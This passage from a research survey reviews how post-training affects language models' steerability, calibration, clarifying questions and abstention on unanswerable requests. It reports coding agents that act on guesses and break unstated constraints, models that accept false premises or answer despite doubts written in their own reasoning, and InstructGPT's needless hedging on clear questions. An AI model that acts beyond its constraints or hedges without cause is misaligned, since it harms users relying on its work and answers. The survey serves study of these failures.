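Averaged over the held-out tasks and all three families, the tuned models' accuracy was only about 1% below the pretrained models', but their loss on multiple-choice questions was more than twice as high. Overconfidence accounts for much of the decline, but not all of it, because accuracy also dropped significantly elsewhere in Spectrum Suite. Someone who reads only the model's top answer would often not notice the overconfidence.

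Overconfidence matters more when a model has to decide whether it knows what a user wants. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated agent could act when it is confident about the user's preference and ask when it isn't. A model that is almost always confident can't use its confidence to decide when to ask.

### Training models to follow the examples again

The same study offers a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which each training text contains a task description and a series of answers in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers, not the description or the questions.

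Before the model sees any answers, it has only the description to rely on, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For each later answer, it does better by updating on the earlier ones. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the training texts, so the model had to work out the task from the answers alone. Training made one pass through about 39,000 texts and used no preference judgments.

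On datasets not used in training, Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in three comparisons, fell in two, and stayed level in the rest. On free-text tasks, the tuned models mostly matched the pretrained ones. The method therefore mainly improved the models' probabilities rather than their accuracy.

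These models started from pretrained weights, so the result does not show that a tuned model can regain what it lost. A further experiment tested this by applying Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned weights. The instruction-tuned models had 2.62 times the multiple-choice loss of the standard Spectrum-tuned models before this training and 1.08 times after it. A fairly small amount of training evidently restored most of the lost ability.

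Practice at predicting many answers in a row may be enough to preserve steerability, even without the variety of tasks in Spectrum Suite. Sorensen and colleagues also trained pretrained models on about 3,900 texts in the same format as Spectrum Suite that covered only ordinary capability tasks. On the steerability tests, these models did about as well as models trained on an equal number of Spectrum Suite texts. However, the Spectrum Suite data did help models produce a wider range of valid answers.

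On general capability benchmarks, Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as the pretrained models they came from and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. The researchers leave open whether one model can be both the best chatbot and the most steerable, or whether users will need separate models.

### When training pushes towards one answer

Comparing released models cannot show which stage of training caused the loss. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) instead trained models themselves, changing one thing at a time, and found that steerability declined. Their prompts contained an explicit instruction rather than examples, so the experiment tests a related ability and does not replicate the Spectrum Tuning comparison.

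The training questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

The researchers then asked new questions with and without an instruction to answer from a particular side. A question counted as steerable only if the model could take either side when told to. Before training, the models were highly steerable. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side by default and became worse at following instructions to take the other one. Under DPO and RLHF, the decline was greater when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline also appeared on topics excluded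 from training.

The training objective doesn't require this. A model could favour individualism when the prompt leaves the choice open and still switch when the user asks. But the training questions didn't reward keeping that flexibility, and the model uses the same weights in both situations.

Dierking and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which answer matched the requested view. On most questions where steering failed, the models could not, so refusal explains only a small part of the problem. The researchers then gave the most heavily trained Llama models extra practice at matching answers to views. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. The two tasks had similarly worded prompts, so some of this recovery may reflect practice with a closely related task.

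The experiment shows that DPO and RLHF can weaken a user's ability to override the default, but supervised fine-tuning weakened it too. The training was far more one-sided than a real developer's. In most runs, every preference pointed the same way, and the preferences came from the dataset's labels instead of human judges. Ordinary preference data contains disagreement and covers many subjects, so it might weaken this ability much less.

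### Who pays for the trade-off

Results from large models contradict the general claim that preference training makes a model worse at using examples. A preference-trained model labels sentiment and summarizes text well without examples, and adding them usually does little harm.

The evidence better supports a narrower trade-off, in which post-training can make the usual answer easier to get but other answers harder, especially when the user conveys what they want through a few examples. This affects people with an unusual filing system, an odd house style or a minority preference. They may need to state the rule as well as illustrate it, although the controlled experiments suggest that even an explicit instruction can become less effective.

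It is still unclear whether preference training further reduces few-shot ability or whether the loss comes entirely from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A direct test would run the flipped-label task and Spectrum Suite on the base, SFT and DPO versions of one open model, such as OLMo 2. Repeating the test at several model sizes would also matter, because Wei and colleagues found that larger models override the labels' usual meaning more easily, and the released models in the Spectrum Tuning study had only 8 to 14 billion parameters.

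## Do they ask what the user meant, or guess?

Language models mostly guess. When a question or task is unclear and nothing encourages them to ask, most released models that researchers have tested answer or start work straight away. Preference training is a plausible cause, because raters usually judge a clarifying question before the user has replied to it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models guess. In an experiment that compared models before and after preference training, DPO and PPO made them ask for further details less often, and at moments that matched human choices less well. Neither method consistently reduced how often models checked what someone meant.

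### Checking understanding in conversation

People who talk to each other build up *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three conversational acts that help to build it:

- A *clarification* checks what the other person has just said. A student writes that she leads her class, a bit like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?"
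- A *follow-up* asks for more. Someone says that friends at work are upset about her leaving for a new job, and the supporter asks whether she is happy about the move.
- An *acknowledgement* only signals understanding, as "I see" does.

This sense of "clarification" is narrow. If a user asks how much paint a bedroom needs, asking how big the room is counts as a follow-up, because the listener has understood the request and only lacks a detail. One test is whether the question sounds natural after "OK". "OK, how big is the room?" does, but "OK, do you mean the bedroom?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification.

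The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In each conversation, one participant acts as the expert. For each of the expert's messages, the researchers gave a model the original human conversation up to that point, had it write the next message, and compared this with what the expert wrote. GPT-4 labelled the acts, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own.

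GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and asked for clarification in 3.1%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its messages and never asked for clarification. The gap varied by setting, and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the English teachers did (11.6% against 12.0%).

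Much of the gap has little to do with ambiguity. Shaikh and colleagues read a sample of cases in which the person had used one of the acts but GPT-3.5 had not. Of the cases they could classify, 44% were acknowledgements that showed empathy, and only about one in six were clarifications.

A model can also ask often but at the wrong moments. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

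$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the person and the model match, because both use the act or neither does. $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses it. Suppose both ask a question in 10% of messages. By chance they would match 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If the person also asked a question in half of the messages where the model did, they match 90% of the time, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A model that asked a question in every message would have a kappa of zero.

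On emotional support, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.12 for follow-ups and zero for clarifications. When pairs of human counsellors continued the same conversations independently, their kappas were 0.36 and 0.48, though the second is based on only four clarifications. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-ups to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, but raised its kappa only to 0.26.

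### Before and after the preference stage

To find out which stage of training produced the gap, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open base model. They first used SFT on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preferred and rejected answers. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and tested each on the emotional support conversations.

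Agreement with people, measured by kappa, showed no trend during SFT but fell as DPO went on. The correlations between training steps and kappa during DPO were -0.70 for follow-ups, -0.89 for acknowledgements and -0.78 for clarifications, where -1 would be a perfectly straight decline. The researchers started DPO from the SFT version with the highest agreement, so part of the fall may have happened because that version's score was high by chance. That explanation is less likely when the correlations are this strong across ten versions.

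The preferences in UltraFeedback come from an AI judge. The researchers also tested versions of Llama 7B that another team had trained on human feedback, with either DPO or PPO after the SFT stage. The table gives the share of messages that contained each act, with kappa in brackets:

| Model | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
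| Mistral 7B, SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama 7B, base | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| Llama 7B, SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama 7B, SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama 7B, SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

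In both families, preference training reduced follow-ups and lowered agreement on all three acts. The drop in follow-ups matters for underspecified requests because a follow-up could supply the missing detail.

The other rates don't all fit the paper's conclusion that preference training reduces these acts whatever the base model or algorithm. In Mistral, DPO raised both acknowledgements and clarifications, and the share of messages with any of the three acts rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. In Llama, PPO raised clarifications from 2.2% to 2.6%, while DPO hardly changed them. Base Llama asked for clarification about as often as people did, and SFT lowered that rate more than DPO did afterwards.

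These numbers are very small. The 100 conversations contain at most 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral's clarifications rose from about five to about ten at most. The margins of error on its kappa scores for clarifications are larger than the scores. The experiment isolates preference training well, but it can't show whether that training makes models less likely to check what a person meant. The models also played a counsellor, which is different from carrying out a vague instruction.

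Shaikh and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. (The paper also gives 18.35% as the rate for the whole dataset, so one of these figures may be an error.) DPO on data like this could teach a model to ask fewer questions.

The difference does not show that the judge disliked questions as such. The researchers counted any question in an answer, including rhetorical ones and closing offers of more help. Answers with questions may also have lost for another reason, such as leaving out something the user wanted. A better test would balance the number of questions in preferred and rejected answers, run DPO again and check whether follow-up questions still fall. Mistral had also been trained on few examples of asking questions even before DPO, because only 11.83% of the UltraChat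 samples used for SFT had a question in the assistant's replies.

### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

A model might fail to ask because it never notices that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

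Su and Cardie put each question to ten models in two ways. In one test, the model had to say whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it had to answer the question, and a second model recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models, without any supporting documents:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked a clarifying question when the question was ambiguous |
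|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Models typically answered more than 95% of the time, though some answered less often. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 85.7% of the ambiguous questions. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, most models asked even less often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

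The second column of the table weakens the title's suggestion that the models know a question is ambiguous and hide it. GPT-4o called most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called most of the clear ones ambiguous. If we average each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question, the best result is 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had little basis for deciding when to ask, and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

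Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards replies that annotators find helpful, so models learn not to express doubt. They did not test this, since all ten models are finished products and the study has no base or SFT versions for comparison. The study's instructions also called for an answer, so models that answered were following them. The models are mostly from 2023 to 2025 (the text names Claude 3.5 models, but one appendix table lists Claude 4.5).

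Newer models behave very differently when the instructions offer asking as an option. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,320 puzzles, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's preference is partly unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that person prefers, the model should choose it without asking. If the preference would change the choice, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the budget and other requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the model should propose relaxing a requirement. Half of the puzzles called for a choice and half for a question or a proposal.

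GPT-6 Astra picked the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on puzzles that needed no intervention because it already had enough information to choose. It erred on about 14% of those puzzles and on less than 1% of the puzzles that did need intervention. Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles that needed no intervention.

This is almost the opposite of what Su and Cardie found, but the newer models had a list of responses to choose from, and the puzzle stated the missing information. Small changes to the instructions still had large effects. In a related test with matched pairs of puzzles, one needing an intervention and one not, Astra got both right in 76.7% of pairs. When Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, this rose to 98.3%. Such results are weak evidence of how readily a model would ask in an open conversation.

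### Coding agents with details missing

A wrong guess does more harm when a model acts on it. A language model working as a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, so one early assumption can affect everything that follows.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged sufficiently detailed. GPT-4o rewrote each report to remove much of the detail. It also played the user, who had the original report and could answer questions about it. The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions did not mention asking, even if a lot of detail was missing.

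The researchers then gave agents either the full report or the shortened one and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. When the instructions neutrally mentioned that agents could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask on 81% of the shortened reports, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 44%. When the instructions called questions critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on only 18% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked on 91% of the shortened reports but also on 95% of the full ones, so its questions did not indicate that it had noticed missing information.

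In a separate run, the models were required to ask questions. Every model then solved significantly more of the shortened tasks than it did without asking, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports. It usually explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and needed about 50% more questions to get similar information.

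Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training discourages questions by putting task completion above everything else. That is plausible, but they tested six models from four developers and did not compare different stages of training. Reinforcement learning does not have to discourage questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used PPO to reward a small Qwen model for asking useful ones.

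Later agents ask more often, but how often varies widely between them. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and gives agents an optional tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models 100 times each on office tasks from *LHAW*. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's, so an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a guess before it asks.

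The most recent of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers models released in 2026. It has 48 tasks, each with six defective versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full version is a request for a precise count of the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the request is for a suitable summary, and when the goal is missing, the request includes the file's name but not what to produce.

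Five models attempted the tasks: two from DeepSeek's V4 series, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the original task and kept to its constraints. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

| What was defective | Asked, if ambiguous | Asked, if missing | Succeeded, if ambiguous | Succeeded, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
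| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most when the goal was missing and much less when it had several readings, perhaps because an agent can start work on a plausible reading but has little to do without a goal. Even when the goal was missing, most agents did not ask. Those that did got no reply, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by substituting the results the same system achieved when given full instructions. By that estimate, success with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%.

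Missing constraints caused a less visible problem. Agents finished the work as often as they did with full instructions, but nearly always broke an unstated rule. The zero in the table is partly due to the study's design, because the tasks included tools that broke these rules and the request didn't prohibit their use. In ordinary use, though, people also leave out rules that seem obvious to them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied a similar danger in 69 families of system administration tasks, using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction left the target unclear.

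How often a model asks for clarification can depend as much on its *harness*, the software that supplies it with context and runs its tools, as on the model itself. Huang and colleagues tested every model with four harnesses. Averaged over the defective tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for clarification in 47.3% of runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0% with OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%), and averaged 13.2% across all four harnesses.

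A sixteenfold difference between two harnesses can't come from training, because the model's weights were the same. A low rate of questions is therefore not necessarily a direct result of preference training. Training still determines how a model responds to each harness, but AM-Bench doesn't compare stages of training, so it doesn't measure that effect.

### Requests revealed over several turns

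A user can also supply missing details without being asked. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. One request begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

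They tested 15 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Average performance fell from about 90% when the model got the whole request at once to 65% when the request was spread over several turns. (The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, apparently calculated differently.) Performance fell even in two-turn conversations.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation many times to separate loss of ability from loss of reliability. Ability, judged by a model's best runs, fell slightly. Reliability fell more, with the gap between the best and worst runs growing a lot for every model. The researchers trace this to models that assume missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it when new information arrives.

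The scoring did not directly penalise an early guess, because the conversation continued after a wrong answer and a later correct one received full credit. The simulated user also kept revealing details whether or not the model asked. So the models failed partly because they did not revise their guesses, which is a separate fault from not asking. Asking first might still have helped by keeping a wrong answer out of the conversation.

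Preference training could encourage early answers if raters reward replies that look complete at each turn. Laban and colleagues did not test this, and their 15 models had all had some form of post-training.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the simulated user, who adds new details but never corrects a wrong assumption. A real person told that Jay's snowballs would be ready in three hours might reply that the model had forgotten about the melting. The paper reports that models recover much of their performance when another step rewrites the user's messages to state the intention explicitly. If that is right, the original experiment overstates how badly a model would do with a user who objects to its mistakes, but not with one who doesn't notice them.

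## Do they notice when a request cannot be answered as posed?

Language models often answer questions that have no correct answer, sometimes after identifying the problem in their written reasoning. In an experiment that followed the same models through successive stages of training, preference training made them more likely to decline such questions. Reasoning training is the more likely cause when a model answers despite a missing fact, while preference training more likely explains needless hedging and much of the overconfidence in models' probabilities.

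### Three kinds of unanswerable question

The question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" rests on a false premise, since leopards have no wings. A dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram has left out the dog's weight, which the owner can supply. "Which country will host the 2050 Olympics?" has no known answer, and no extra detail from the user would provide one.

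A fluent answer can win a comparison in each case. A rater who doesn't know that a premise is false sees a direct answer as responsive and a correction as a quibble. A reply that assumes a dog weighs 20 kilograms and calculates a dose of 100 milligrams looks more complete than one with no number, and the rater never learns the dog's actual weight. A prediction about 2050 can't be proved wrong when the rater compares the replies.

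Instructions to raters can reverse this. If a developer asks raters to reward admitted uncertainty, they prefer the cautious reply, and the reward model may learn to favour caution even when the answer is clear.

Ouyang and colleagues saw both faults in the largest InstructGPT model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. The reply did not address whether anyone needs to eat socks at all. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density.

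The researchers suspect that the hedging came partly from their own instruction to reward "epistemic humility". They attribute the acceptance of false premises to a shortage of training prompts that contain them. They chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often either fault occurred. GPT-3 also went along with the socks question, so RLHF apparently failed to remove that fault but did not create it.

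### How AbstentionBench measures abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. They made three of the datasets themselves by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The table gives an example of each type of question and the share on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained:

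| Type | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When is *Game of Thrones* coming to Netflix? | 53% |
| Out-of-date knowledge | What is the latest *Rings of Power* season's current audience score? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | What does the university hold every February? (The passage mentions no February event.) | 69% |
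| Underspecified intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |

The main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The researchers also measured *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but it was high for most models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the replies, counting "I don't know", a clarifying question, a corrected premise, or a separate answer for each reading as abstention. A model can therefore score high on underspecified intent while rarely asking what the user meant.

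The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a test sample, but it missed about one in six of the abstentions that people had identified. Its instructions also included the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that labels could be wrong. Including this label may have shifted the judge's verdicts towards it.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the highest average recall, at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that larger instruction-tuned or reinforcement-trained models were not consistently better at abstaining.

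Results on missing facts varied widely. The 8-billion-parameter Llama abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems whose context had been deleted. On MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions without the patient's details, abstention recall fell close to zero. A list of options may encourage a model to pick one.

### Abstention after each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Llama 3.1 base models and the versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. Accuracy here means accuracy on the answerable questions.

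| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| SFT | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DPO | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

DPO raised recall by 10 percentage points at both model sizes, and accuracy by 9. These gains contradict the general claim that preference training makes models answer unanswerable requests. The base models' scores are harder to interpret, because a base model may ramble instead of answering.

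Underspecified contexts were the main exception. Post-training made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at noticing when a passage or problem lacked a necessary detail, with a sharp drop during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such examples. The demonstrations that the model imitates are therefore a likelier source of this problem than the preference judgments.

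The choice of data also matters within the same general method. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went through several rounds of SFT and DPO, had a recall of 66%. The Tülu version, which started from the same base model, had a recall of 53% after DPO.

The last stage of Tülu training, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered recall by one or two percentage points. Two models with more extensive reasoning training showed much larger losses, averaging 24 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 46%, compared with 66% for the Llama 3.3 model it started from, and s1.1-32B scored 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

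Both of those models learned by imitating reasoning written by other models, so their losses show the effect of that material. Only the Tülu comparison directly measures the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, scored 66%, so a large loss is not inevitable.

When the researchers raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its recall stayed level or fell. They ended the reasoning by adding words that announced a final answer, which may have exaggerated the failure. A system prompt that told models to question faulty requests raised recall without causing many unnecessary abstentions, which suggests that part of the failure is a default that instructions can change.

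### Problems with one missing premise

Deleting all the context leaves an obvious gap. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made subtler problems by removing a single condition. They define a missing-premise problem as one whose full set of premises $P$ supports exactly one answer to the question $Q$, but whose reduced set does not:

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1$$

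Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of answers that follow logically from the premises, and $P_i$ is the premise removed. Without $P_i$, there may be many possible answers or none.

The researchers removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and one premise from each of 58 competition problems. They also wrote formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and swapped the questions between stories, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. GPT-4o judged whether each reply identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information. These are the results for the school problems:

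| Model | Abstained when a number was missing | Reply length in tokens, number missing | Reply length in tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

The first two models had no special reasoning training, and their replies were about equally long for complete and incomplete problems. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing as when the problem was complete, but only o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B are the most useful pair to compare, because s1.1 is a version of Qwen with added reasoning training.

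Models often failed to act on doubts they had already written down. In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included doubts about whether the problem was solvable, on average by about the second step. A model that doubts every problem would also score highly on that measure, but R1 used hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might" about 45 times per reply when the number was missing and about 4 times when the problem was complete. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

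Fan and colleagues blame the habit on reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without limiting length, and suggest that it spreads when other models learn to imitate the resulting models. They tested only whether it spreads. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the undefined formulas, it wrote longer replies to the school problems and abstained less often.

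Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns $c$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p$ on average, so the model should answer only when $p > c$. When abstaining earns nothing, any guess that might be right is better than abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests a model trained with a reward for "I don't know", using values of $c$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and a sentence in the prompt indicating which one applies.

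Later models still have the problem, but further training can reduce it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that current models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3-Thinking and from 18.6% to 52.7% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1, though both still detected missing information more often than they abstained. Since reinforcement learning can also teach models to abstain, the problem more likely comes from what developers reward and which examples they include than from reinforcement learning itself.

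### False premises and factual questions in 2026

In recent tests, models differed widely in how they responded to false premises. *BullshitBench v2*, by the GitHub developer petergpt, gives models 100 questions built on nonsense. Three judge models decide whether each reply clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it or accepts it, according to Steel.dev. In May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 premises, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

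According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when newer Claude models began to object to it more than 70% of the time. Developers have largely not disclosed how they trained these models, so the results don't show whether preference data or reasoning training contributed to the improvement. More reasoning does not reliably help. AI Productivity reports that GPT-5.4 clearly rejected 42% of the nonsense premises at its highest reasoning setting and 48% with reasoning turned off, a difference that could be chance on a test of about this size.

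Neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor preference training obviously causes models to accept false premises. The GPT-3 base model also accepted them, and Tülu got better at abstaining on most types of question during both its SFT and DPO stages. The simplest explanation remains the one Ouyang and colleagues suggested, a shortage of suitable training examples.

Newer models can abstain less than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. These questions have answers, so the result concerns the model's judgment of its own knowledge.

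### Confidence in token probabilities

A model can express confidence in an answer through the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens or by stating it in the text, as in "I'm 90% sure". Preference training can affect one without affecting the other.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), the best-known early evidence on token probabilities, compared the model before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions and found that its confidence matched its accuracy less well afterwards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites the report as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by concentrating probability on fewer answers. GPT-4's probabilities could still be informative. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers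 at a similar level of confidence were right 55% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the Mistral-7B base model with versions after SFT and after SFT plus DPO. It measured each model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, counting different wordings of the same answer together. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

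The paper attributes this to the training loss. Pre-training and SFT use a *proper loss*, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If a text continues one way 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 70%. DPO's loss has no such minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found DPO the worst calibrated of the methods it compared, and reduced the calibration error with further fine-tuning designed for that purpose.

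The effect is not universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested, on all three measures of confidence. Qwen3's post-training involves more than preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of DPO or RLHF.

Developers can also correct the probabilities afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the base version of Gemma-3-12B to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The same method reduced the error on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT and DPO.

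### Confidence stated in words

Leng and colleagues asked models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared a Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and a Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. The SFT versions gave a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave high ones.

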